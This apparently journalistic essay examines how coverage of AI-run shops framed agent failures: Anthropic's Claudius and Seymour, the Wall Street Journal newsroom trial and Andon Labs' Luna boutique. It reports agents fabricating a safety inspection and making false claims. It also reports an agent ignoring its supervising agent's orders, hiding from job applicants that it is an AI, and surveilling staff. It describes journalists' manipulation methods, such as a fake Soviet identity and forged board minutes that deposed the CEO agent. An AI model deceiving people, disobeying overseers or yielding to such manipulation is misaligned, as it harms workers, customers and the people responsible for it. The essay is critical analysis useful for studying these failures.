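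The two episodes may not be exactly the same fault. One is euphoric and the other catastrophic, and the nuclear messages came from a single agent's reasoning while it waited for people to answer. But under the heading of escalation, the Safety Report also includes a milder exchange between two agents about stocking gym memberships, in which a possible $500 a month becomes an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Its vocabulary and tone are close to those of the transcendence messages. The founders described both kinds of behavior to Latent Space, recalling agents that talked all night in more and more capital letters and a cluster of messages that a language model had labeled religious and existential.

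| Behavior | Andon Labs, August 2025 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway language between agents | "Escalation", a serious risk where misunderstandings could be dangerous | "dreamily chatting all night" |
| Talk of building an empire | The only concerning behavior related to power-seeking | "a little too dramatic" for a small fridge |
| Giving in to customers | Misalignment | The outlook of "a friend who just wants to be nice" |
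| Giving a customer a position of power | An "interesting and unexpected" case of misalignment, in which an agent made a customer chairman of its board | "Imposter CEO" |

Anthropic did point readers to a more serious discussion. A footnote to the word "transcendence" cites the Claude 4 system card, the document published with those models to report their abilities, tests and known risks. The card describes an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 were connected and left to talk freely. They nearly always discussed consciousness, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, mutual gratitude and sometimes silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to drift toward from many starting points.

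The system card treats this behavior as a matter of model welfare, the question of whether a model might have experiences that count morally. Three publications therefore present very similar talk as, respectively, a possible form of well-being, a safety hazard and an office joke. The card also reports a finding relevant to safety, two pages after the one in the footnote. In automated alignment tests that gave the model a task or role, it drifted into the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. In one of these, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and Claude went from planning a criminal network to writing fragments of Buddhist verse. The drift may have made that conversation safer, but it would be less desirable in an agent with useful work to finish.

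Petersson hypothesized to Latent Space that telling a helpful assistant to be a ruthless CEO changes it only on the surface. After two agents talk for a few hours, their own words fill most of the context, little outside input remains to correct them, and they converge on what they were trained to be. This would explain both the all-night mutual praise and Seymour's habit of giving in whenever Claudius described a customer's difficult situation.

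Later research fits the hypothesis fairly well. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), language models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved toward an endpoint characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each shifted toward the other, but unequally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward its partners' styles. Anthropic had noted that Seymour shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A CEO built on a different model would have had different blind spots, but these results suggest it might also have drifted toward Claudius.

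The spiritual version is not unique to Anthropic's models either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all reached the spiritual phase in the first half of long dialogues and stayed there. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the models that ran the shop in phase two. Better prompts seem to have suppressed the behavior there, but the model still had the tendency without them. A company that connects two such agents without knowing about the problem would have to rediscover it.

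### What each telling adds and loses

The lighter version has advantages. Anthropic's post almost certainly reached far more people than a sixteen-page PDF from a small startup, and it disclosed that the agents nearly entered an illegal contract, offered an unlawful wage and accepted a false election result. Anthropic also said plainly that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, and ended by calling the design of guardrails one of the industry's "trickiest and most important challenges". The Decoder's report included all of this and also covered the transcendence messages, though only as a strange way for two agents to understand their business relationship.

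Anthropic's post is also the more quantitative of the two. Andon Labs printed eight examples and described their frequency with words such as "many" and "regularly", so a reader can't tell how often an agent escalated or lied. Seymour's eight approvals for every refusal would be more useful than any figure in the Safety Report to someone deciding whether to put one AI agent in charge of another.

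The comic version leaves out what kind of fault occurred. A reader who knows about escalation can look for it in an agent that schedules hospital staff, and will know that one warning sign is an agent that writes more and uses its tools less. The anecdote about two agents chatting about eternity is accurate, but readers learn only about Seymour Cash from it, not where else the fault might appear or what it would do there. I think this is a more serious loss than the omission of any single detail.

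Omitting these categories doesn't always help Anthropic. Phase two doesn't cover deception, but all three examples of deception in the Safety Report came from OpenAI's models, so leaving them out of a post about Claude isn't a sign of concealment. The post also doesn't mention that months of provocation at these machines produced no refusal to shut down, a finding about power-seeking that would have reassured readers more than any joke.

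Andon Labs also introduced distortions when it announced the safety report. Its short post on the forum LessWrong, *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* (2025), led with the funniest quotations, including the nuclear messages and the false safety inspection, which the author called a "personal 'favorite'". The report had cautiously described what resembled intentional deception, but in the post this became "deliberate deception". The post also joined three separate passages of the model's reasoning with ellipses, so that "But it's fine" seems to refer to the inspection data, when in the full text it refers to the invented link. The model did fabricate the inspection, but the edited quotation makes the story funnier.

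Andon Labs co-founder Petersson told Latent Space that the company chooses projects by asking what would be fun, and that the real-life shop seemed "maybe also scientifically useful". He gave a more serious reason for publishing detailed accounts of what the agents do. He said that people who think AI systems are only chatbots will find talk of pausing AI development ridiculous, and he wants them to see that the systems are much more than that. This is his own account of his motives, and it doesn't show what Anthropic intended. But if it is accurate, at least one of the partners tells these stories to make people take agents more seriously.

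Seymour and Claudius were still working together in 2026, on a newer model and with a better division of labor. Backlund described a recent incident in which Seymour ordered Claudius not to buy an item on Amazon because Seymour would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout, finished it, and cheerfully announced the purchase just below Seymour's message. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about its job. The founders told this as a story about an employee close to being fired. It also bears on the Safety Report's question of whether an operations agent would ever sidestep its CEO. Backlund's account suggests that Claudius hadn't read the message in time, which would make this a coordination failure rather than disobedience, though the two earlier occasions remain unexplained.

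## The Wall Street Journal's vending machine and the charge of advertising

For most of 2025, Claudius and its sister agents sold snacks to people who worked at AI companies or close to them. In mid-November, Anthropic invited *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom to be the first outsiders to try a newer, supposedly smarter version. Joanna Stern, then the paper's technology columnist, accepted because it sounded fun. Her article about the next three weeks, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, is as funny as anything Anthropic wrote about the shop. It also led some readers to accuse the company and the newspaper of advertising.

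The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to it and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius's only information about its stock came from people. Andon Labs built and set up the system. Stern added a makeshift security camera, took in the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged their contents. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own.

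### Free snacks and a PlayStation

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that had lost money in Anthropic's lunchroom that spring. Before Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists, only a handful of colleagues were in it, and the agent kept to its rules, telling one journalist that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions".

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to persuade Claudius that it dated from 1962 and stood in a university basement in Soviet Moscow. Claudius gave in and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on a Monday when everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and must stop charging for goods. Barry had made up the rule,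 which would have had nothing to do with prices even if it were real, but Claudius set every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 (for "marketing purposes"), a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz wine, and gave them all away. It also offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. One morning Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there.

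By then, Stern wrote, Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. That could mean it had lost slightly more than its starting money, or that its balance was $1,000 below zero and it had lost over $2,000. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, evidently assumed the second, since it reported that Claudius had spent more than twice its budget. In its own headline, the *Journal* mentioned only "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because it returned the PlayStation.

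A person probably approved the order for a PlayStation 5, the best-known detail of the story. The console costs several times the $80 that Claudius could spend alone, if that limit was in force. Anthropic wrote of its own shops that Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that it would check with a human before buying anything. In the cases that Andon Labs described in August, the human check had stopped an absurd email and a sale of $5 laptops, but in the newsroom it apparently didn't stop the most absurd order. A tester could reasonably allow such an order to see how far an agent will go.

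### The forged board papers

After a week, the newsroom got the second version, which ran on the newer Sonnet 4.5. It included Seymour Cash, the CEO agent that Anthropic had added to restrain Claudius. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again refused price cuts and special orders.

Long came back with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's employees. Long also supplied minutes of a board meeting, which named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and halted all for-profit vending. Stern thought the document was obviously AI-generated. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, which resisted at first but accepted the coup after the two discussed it, and everything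 was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up with conversations and it lost track of its goals. That explanation is plausible for the 140 messages about Moscow but less convincing for the forged papers, because an agent with an empty context window would have had the same trouble telling a real board resolution from a fake one. A human manager could have called a lawyer or asked one of the supposed directors in person. Seymour also heard about the coup from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise, so Long had to deceive only Claudius to influence both agents.

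### Disaster, road map or incident

Stern saw the trial as "a complete disaster", but Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, treated everything the journalists broke as something to fix on the way to more capable agents. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. He also said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this much chaos was enormous progress. That may be right about the second version, but the model that bought the fish was the one from the spring, so the first week can't show progress since then.

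Graham also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to the public. Anthropic added in its post that it had built no new defenses against jailbreaks, messages written to make a model break its rules. The trial may therefore exaggerate how easily people could fool a well-defended commercial agent. But nobody tested the public version for comparison, and safeguards against helping with weapons might do little to stop a model from giving away wine.

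Stern's verdict was harsher than the rest of the article, which makes Claudius about as likeable as an Anthropic publicist could have. The article opens with a résumé for Claudius, listing "generosity" among its skills, and asks whether readers would be more forgiving if they knew the applicant was an AI. Stern found that Claudius had become "an oddly real presence" whom colleagues teased and tried to outwit, and judged that people were closer to accepting AI coworkers than to having AI that makes money. When Andon Labs shut the agent down, people said goodbye, and Claudius replied that its biggest dream was to prove that a digital agent could build something meaningful with humans. The newsroom kept the fish and considered it Claudius's successor.

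The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the trial as *Incident 1313*. The entry names Anthropic as the alleged developer, and the *Journal* and Andon Labs as both the alleged deployers and the alleged victims. Its only source is Stern's article, and it uses the article's publication date, December 18, 2025, because nobody had recorded when the losses began.

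The entry makes the trial easy to find and compare with other failures, but it is not the result of an investigation. Software assigned the category, "lack of capability or robustness". That fits the agent's adoption of a Soviet identity, but the forged minutes were closer to a security breach, which has its own category. The software also marked the cause as "unintentional", which refers to whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, not to why Anthropic arranged the trial or whether it wanted publicity. The entry has no severity rating, so measuring the harm done by AI by counting entries would give a free fish the same weight as a death.

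### The case for calling it advertising

The day after the article appeared, Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, called it all "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. Ploum, an engineer who writes science fiction in French, was reacting mainly to the *Journal*'s video. Ploum objects to the lesson viewers take from it, which is that AI is funny and not very good yet, so somebody must improve it. Viewers who laugh at the agent's failures have stopped asking why anyone would want an agent to run a vending machine, when ordinary machines have worked for nearly a century and people still had to stock this one by hand. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of hiding the failure.

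Ploum thinks this makes having AI everywhere seem normal, "even if it is completely stupid". Anthropic noticed something similar, writing that having an AI-run business in its office had become "surprisingly normal" and that this deserved research of its own. Neither Anthropic nor Stern described getting people used to AI as a goal, but those who spent time with the machine seem to have become used to it.

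The essay also records how the most serious remark in the video became the setup for a joke about game consoles. An Anthropic employee warned that Claude could run your business, but that you might come in one day and find it had locked you out. A journalist added, "Or has ordered 100 PlayStations." The employee was presumably Graham, who used nearly the same line in a *60 Minutes* interview quoted in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

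Ploum's charge can be made stronger. Running a snack machine is a trivial job, and a reader who enjoys seeing Claude fail at it may never question whether Claude is good at serious work, such as programming or analysis. The story can leave that claim unstated because the failure is funny only to readers who already assume Claude is capable. On this view, people who think they are mocking Anthropic are accepting what it most wants them to believe.

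An early admission of failure could also help Anthropic later. Graham told Stern that he expected Claudius, or a model like it, to make people a lot of money one day. If Anthropic announces that this has happened, many readers will remember that it was frank when the shop was failing. The company also has some control over when the shop succeeds. It could add ordinary software that blocks any sale below cost, and keep adding such rules until the shop reliably profits. Readers might then credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the rules around it.

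Andon Labs, whose agents were famous for losing money, has already had something like this payoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, presents the machine as the start of a success story, saying it "evolved into AI-run stores and cafes within a year". The article came out of a June 2026 summit for chief operating officers, where Lukas Petersson, the firm's co-founder, spoke about the future of management. Fortune, which organized the summit, told attendees that the firm had "gained notoriety" when the machine in Anthropic's office went "hilariously off the rails", and promised them "real insights" beneath the chaos. Fortune had also run its own machine for the event.

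FlowingData, a blog about data and statistics, found the story a little less amusing on the assumption that Anthropic knew what would happen. There is good evidence that it did. Graham had laughed on CBS about how much money Claudius had lost because it "kept getting scammed by our employees", one of whom got $200 out of it by claiming that it had already promised a discount. The interview had also shown that the machine made good television. Anthropic wrote that the more adversarial testers on its staff could still trick even the improved Claudius. It then gave the newsroom both the old setup and the new one, without extra defenses, and invited reporters to attack them.

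The newspaper gained as well. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), one of the hosts described Stern's experiments as "the stunt type of stuff" and singled out the vending machine as a favorite. Stern had left the *Journal* by then to start a media company, and promised "still stunts". She said a journalist with a following can keep more of the money from subscriptions, video and events by working alone. A hit video is valuable to someone in that position, even if nobody had the new company in mind when filming it. Ploum offers no evidence that Anthropic paid for the coverage, but the charge of advertising doesn't require a payment, because both sides could get what they wanted without one.

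### What counts against it

Anthropic did not control the copy, as an advertiser normally would. Stern could read the private channel where Claudius and Seymour discussed the business, and the newsroom could see its own side of every conversation. Outsiders never had such access to the original shop, whose full logs Anthropic kept. The journalists chose the attacks and wrote the story, but Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the models and the guardrails, and Andon Labs ended the trial.

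The coverage is also hard to reconcile with the idea that failing at snacks makes Claude look good at everything else. Wilkins concluded that the technology was "woefully underdeveloped for real-world economic tasks". WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) told listeners not to rush to hire an AI bot for the job unless they wanted to lose a lot of money. AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025) asked what hope marketers have of making agents work if agents can't reliably buy snacks. These writers all rejected the flattering assumption, though they follow publicity, technology or the news professionally, and casual readers may have reacted differently.

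AdExchanger also doubted that the publicity was good for Anthropic. It thought the stunt would have been fun a few years earlier, when people were still giggling at AI-generated pictures, but that companies now trying to make money with agents were running into similar problems. It asked why Anthropic would test the machine "with journalists, of all people". Anthropic said that its employees had grown tired of tricking Claudius and that it wanted "an adversarial environment we didn't control". That explains why it needed outsiders but not why it chose journalists, when professional security testers could have done the work under a confidentiality agreement. However, investigative reporters are unusually persistent and know how companies work, which helped Long think of using forged minutes to suspend a chief executive.

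That attack is the best argument that the trial was a real test. Anthropic already knew that Claudius was gullible, and an employee had once talked it into recognizing the wrong CEO. Long showed that a second agent, added partly to prevent giveaways, would back down when shown a document that neither agent could verify. A company planning to let agents approve invoices would want to know this. Even when failure is expected, a test can show how a system fails, as a crash test does for a car maker.

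Anthropic said less about the finding in public than Graham's talk of a road map would suggest. Its post about phase two came out on the same day as Stern's article, so the two organizations had probably coordinated their timing, as is common. The post spends one short paragraph on the newsroom. It mentions the "creative ways" reporters got free stuff and refers readers to the *Journal* for the rest, but it omits the losses and the forged papers and proposes no fix. It lists three locations for the shop, all in cities where Anthropic has offices and none at the newspaper, so its chart of improving profits apparently excludes the newsroom. Someone who read only the company's post would learn that the new version was doing much better, but not that it had given everything away.

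### Which parts of the charge can be tested

The claim about flattering assumptions is the easiest to test. Researchers could give one group Stern's article and another an unrelated article of similar length, then ask both how far they would trust Claude to write software or check a contract. If the charge is right, the first group should trust it more. A third group could read a plain list of the same failures to show whether the comedy made a difference. To test the claim about later credibility, researchers could show everyone an announcement that Claudius had become profitable and see whether people who already knew about the fish believed it more readily.

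Anthropic could settle much of the argument about foreseeability by publishing what its staff expected before the trial. The trial was useful as research if the forged documents surprised them, but if they had predicted both the forgery and the giveaways, they learned little and publicity becomes a larger part of the explanation. One could in principle measure each side's gains through sales inquiries, video views and subscriptions, but these would not prove much, because newspapers benefit from every good story, including those that ruin the companies they cover.

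Ploum's own version is harder to test because it treats praise for Claude as advertising and ridicule as even better advertising, so no article about the machine could count against it. The theory becomes testable only if someone specifies what the audience is supposed to believe afterward.

### What the companies have said about their reasons

Project Vend seems to have been Andon Labs' idea rather than Anthropic's. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs wanted to try its simulation in real life but feared that people would vandalize a machine in a public place. It pitched the project to its contacts at Anthropic, who said that it sounded fun and offered some space. This is one founder's recollection a year later, but it makes the original shop look more like a favor Anthropic agreed to than a communications campaign. His account doesn't cover the invitation to the *Journal*, which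 came after the story had proved popular.

Anthropic officially explains the experiment as research. Its first post said that society needs more data on what AI can and cannot do as it becomes part of the economy. In December, Anthropic added that simulations go only so far, and that running a real shop had exposed it to situations nobody expected. Graham told CBS News, more loosely, that the aim was to measure how well models act on their own by running "as many weird experiments as possible". Lewis-Kraus also saw an attempt to anticipate the automation of commerce. These are all reasons to run the experiment, and the red team's mandate to publicize its findings explains why Anthropic published something, but none of this explains why it published the experiment as comedy.

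Andon Labs has been much more open about wanting attention. In its August report, it said that it hoped to expose safety problems before they caused widespread harm, and to encourage discussion. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an earlier interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson called informing the public one of the firm's "side quests" and said it was a reason for choosing vending machines, which are tangible and familiar. In the same interview, his co-founder Axel Backlund gave the more practical reason that a vending machine produces data quickly. People will walk past a well-placed one even if its manager is terrible, while a new online shop may get no visitors.

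The founders also understand the value of attention. They told Latent Space that almost nobody noticed Vending-Bench for its first couple of months, despite their own tweets, until a stranger's post went viral. Backlund advised other test builders to publish their tests and try to get them noticed, because an AI company will then probably take an interest. Petersson said the office machines had appealed to AI companies partly because they got researchers to chat more with their own models. When asked what kinds of business the firm would try next, he said it would choose whatever told the story best.

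The firm's desire for good stories influences which findings it looks for, but those findings aren't always harmless. Petersson described asking Claude, before one model's release, to search the records of its simulated business for anything interesting enough to tweet about. Earlier searches had found little, but this one turned up repeated lying and price-fixing, and the founders no longer found the results merely entertaining.

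These statements show that Andon Labs seeks publicity for its mission and its business. None of them shows a plan to improve Anthropic's reputation by telling funny stories about its failures. Anthropic's internal discussions about whom to invite after its own employees got bored, and why it chose a newspaper, would be better evidence, but the company has not published them.

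## The AI-run boutique in San Francisco and its headlines

The employees and reporters who persuaded Claudius to give up its stock were playing a game, and they mostly won. But in April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with authority over staff who had applied for a job. News reports published within two weeks of each other portrayed Luna as a muddled manager who buys too many candles and as a liar who spies on the staff.

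### The shop and its manager

According to the local news site SFist (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at Union and Webster streets and told Luna, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna had a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna made nearly all the other decisions, including the branding, merchandise, opening hours, hiring and a mural. The shop sells candles, prints, games and books, including Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) compares the shop to any other boutique "with mediocre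 home decor".

Axios called the shop "Anthropic-backed", though Bloomberg mentions only Anthropic's earlier work with Andon Labs on the vending machine. Andon Labs, not Anthropic, publishes the reports about Luna, so any credit for candor belongs to the smaller firm. Anthropic's name still appears in much of the coverage because Luna runs on Claude.

Luna recruited its staff by posting job listings and interviewing people by phone, as blooloop's *Andon Market* describes. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. In a launch post that Fortune (2026) quotes, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added "for now."

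### From players to employees

In Anthropic's lunchroom, the agent's eagerness to please benefited the people it dealt with. Those who fooled Claudius might get a tungsten cube, and the companies that had set up the experiment bore the loss. Luna's employees depend on the agent for their hours, pay and work rules. When Claudius forgot to restock the fridge, a colleague went without a drink, but a manager who forgets a shift can leave someone without a day's wages. In the terms of Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, mistakes may be no more likely than before, but they are more severe.

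Employees are also less free to treat an AI-run business as a joke. A journalist risks nothing by telling a vending machine that it lives in the Soviet Union, but a shop assistant who tries the same trick on an AI boss might lose their job.

Applicants had the weakest position, because some of them may not have known they were in an experiment. RetailWire, a trade publication, reports that Luna did not tell potential hires it was an AI unless they asked. Candidates would think to ask only if they already suspected that the interviewer was software. Luna said that putting this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That explains only the listing, so it is unclear exactly what Luna told people on the phone. But if the fact would have deterred good applicants, it mattered to their decision, and the silence most affected those who would have declined.

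Human recruiters also leave unattractive facts out of job listings, but Andon Labs wrote Luna's instructions and could have required disclosure in one sentence. It may have wanted to see what Luna would do without such a rule. That is reasonable to test, but the test used real applicants.

### Candles, lies and women's pay

Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared on April 23, and Accounting Today reprinted it under the same headline. Only half a sentence of the article is about the candles. Luna's creators thought the agent managed inventory fairly well, but it had ordered too many types of scented candles. The small mistake was therefore too much variety, and not clearly too many candles.

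Near the end, the Bloomberg article mentions in parentheses a more serious problem than the surplus candles. Andon Labs' staff step in on personnel matters, such as working out how to pay people for shifts that Luna cancels unexpectedly. Elsewhere the article describes how Luna decided "on a whim" not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then changed course after talking to the team. The candles cost the shop some money, but workers would have lost pay for canceled shifts if they had depended on Luna alone. Bloomberg's reporter also raised the large questions, including whether an AI should have to identify itself in an interview and whether it should be able to fire people, but the headline was about the candles.

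Twelve days earlier, AOL had reported in a headline that the AI had "lied, surveilled workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan". The incidents came from NBC News, which chose a lighter headline, "AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?" *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes both headlines.

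The evidence for lying is that Luna made false statements. It indicated that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and the OECD entry mentions false claims about ordering products and signing the lease, which Andon Labs had signed. But lying requires knowing that the statement is false, and these reports include none of Luna's reasoning that would show it knew. Hallucination explains the tea claim just as well. The distinction makes little practical difference to a supplier who relies on an order Luna never placed, but it affects the remedy. Making the agent check its records can reduce hallucination but may not stop deliberate deception, because the agent may have already read them.

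Luna did monitor workers. According to RetailWire, it saw one using a phone during a slow hour and then added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook. Many human managers have done the same after looking at security footage. An agent could go further, because it could in principle review every minute of every shift and can rewrite the rules as soon as it sees behavior it has reason to discourage.

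The person in Afghanistan was a painter, and the OECD entry attributes the attempted hire to a system error. This is the funniest item in AOL's headline and probably the least important. Because it comes last, the lying and surveillance listed before it also read like bloopers.

SFist ran an even odder combination in its April 21 headline: "AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles". The site listed that headline again in August, beneath *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Possible sex discrimination is a more serious problem than a surplus of candles, and putting them together in a headline invites readers to laugh at both.

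Bloomberg's article gives only one employee's pay. Luna offered Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour, and he negotiated it up to $24. "I talked myself into a pretty good pay," he said. The extra $3 is a 14 percent raise, worth about $6,200 a year to someone working full-time. His raise suggests one way women could end up earning less without the model favoring men, since an agent that gives in to pressure will pay the most to the people who push hardest. This would be the same sycophancy that led Claudius to give customers discounts.

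That is only a possible explanation, because Bloomberg doesn't report what any woman earned or whether she bargained. A pay gap among so few employees also couldn't show that the model is biased in general. A researcher could test for bias by running the same pay negotiation several hundred times and changing only the applicant's name. A woman who earns less for equal work loses money whether or not the model is biased in general, and under the federal Equal Pay Act she doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to discriminate.

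The OECD's monitor classified the harm at the shop differently from one news article to the next. Software makes these classifications, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. The April entry draws on three articles, two of which have the same headline. For AOL's article, the software found harm to workers' rights and conditions. For NBC's, it also found emotional and reputational harm to the painter, and for the third it found potential legal breaches. Incident counts from such a database therefore depend partly on how reporters describe events and how software classifies them.

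### Seventeen late arrivals

On August 14, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone. The handbook Luna had written called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint from the business magazine *Inc.*, reports that nothing happened for weeks because the handbook had, as Andon Labs put it, "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

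Stan reports that Luna responded to the problem with warnings and extra training over months, but took no action on the employee's contract. Meanwhile the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours. Barmann says that when the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card, Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

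Andon Labs eventually told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a conversation would be best, which Pirate Wires (2026) took to mean a conversation with a human. Luna then quickly recommended a replacement, who had missed their first interview.

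People therefore raised the question, checked the answer and delivered the news. The question was also leading. When owners tell a manager to reread the attendance rules and think about whether someone fits, the manager can guess what they have in mind, and a model trained to be agreeable is especially likely to go along. Barmann thought Luna seemed to have been "led to this decision" by the humans behind the project.

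The claim that this was a first came from Andon Labs, which wrote on social media that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". In its longer account, the company disclosed that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Many readers would have seen the claim without that qualification. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, for example, states in its summary that humans reviewed and carried out the decision, which contradicts the impression its headline gives. The Star's headline compared Luna, the shop's manager, to the Terminator, although Luna had overlooked months of lateness. Stan was more careful and warned readers that "the conversation logs say something else."

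Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models, which is a better test of what AI managers would do than the single dismissal. It found that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The Star does not explain whether these models also received the hint. If they did, the replays show that strong models agree to a dismissal when the owner suggests it, but not that they would start one themselves. Reports also disagree about which model Luna was using by then, which matters if a model's strength affects the verdict. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star names the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

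### A forgetful boss

The opposite version of the story, in which a scatterbrained manager can't remember its own rules, is closer to what happened, but it is far too reassuring. An employee who has arrived late a dozen times without losing the job has some reason to think that lateness is tolerated. Luna then returned to the lateness rule because somebody outside the shop told it to look for the rule. Another employee with the same record might have kept the job for as long as nobody at Andon Labs asked. Luna had paid enough attention to the handbook in April to tighten its rules on phones, so staff could not know which rules were in force on a given day.

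In this case, the lost memory helped the employee for a while, but the same fault could harm another. If Luna approved a worker's late start for a medical appointment, lost the message, and later searched its records for unexcused lateness, it would find a late arrival and no excuse. Its recommendation to dismiss the worker would then look well documented. A human reviewer would catch the error only by asking the worker or checking independent records.

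Andon Labs' review was not very independent, because the people who checked Luna's recommendation had prompted it. That may not have mattered in this case, since the employee had been late 17 times. Petersson, the firm's co-founder, said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". But a firm that runs one small shop for research has time to discuss each case. A chain with several hundred AI managers would have a strong incentive to approve their recommendations in batches, and an assurance that decisions don't rest on "an AI's judgment alone" would then mean very little.

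The coworker whom Pirate Wires interviewed was not alarmed. He called his work "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He confirmed that the dismissed colleague had been unreliable and said he was more worried about the shop's failure to make money. This is good evidence against the portrayal of Luna as merciless. But it comes from a worker who kept his job, and The Star's article neither names the dismissed employee nor gives their side.

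OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) gives even less recognition to the harm that employee suffered. The entry lists workers among those affected, but it classifies the harm as economic and describes it as the shop's financial losses. Its full title presents the dismissal as "Leading to Financial Losses", although the shop had already been losing money since April. Someone searching the monitor for people harmed by automated dismissals would instead find a record of a business's self-inflicted losses.

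### The accounts

Andon Market had lost around $13,000 by late April. According to Bloomberg, Luna calculated that the shop would have to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. That looks too low if it refers to sales. Sales of $500 a day would bring in $15,000 over 30 days, and rent is $7,500 a month. The shop's website lists 56 opening hours a week, so one attendant at Luna's first offer of $21 an hour would cost about $5,100 a month. That would leave $2,400 to cover electricity, any second attendant and the stock needed to make $15,000 in sales. The $500 figure works only if wages come out of another budget or if it refers to profit on goods rather than sales.

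The shop still had not made a profit in mid-August, Stan reports. In a September article for the German technology site ComputerBase, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer summed up the results as losses for the business but contented employees. The losses don't embarrass the founders much, because they had said from the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. They are more awkward for Luna's own account. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, the agent concedes that curiosity about AI brings customers in only once, and that without skill at the actual business "this fails fast". But the shop can keep running at a loss for some time, because its owner is paying for a three-year lease as an experiment.

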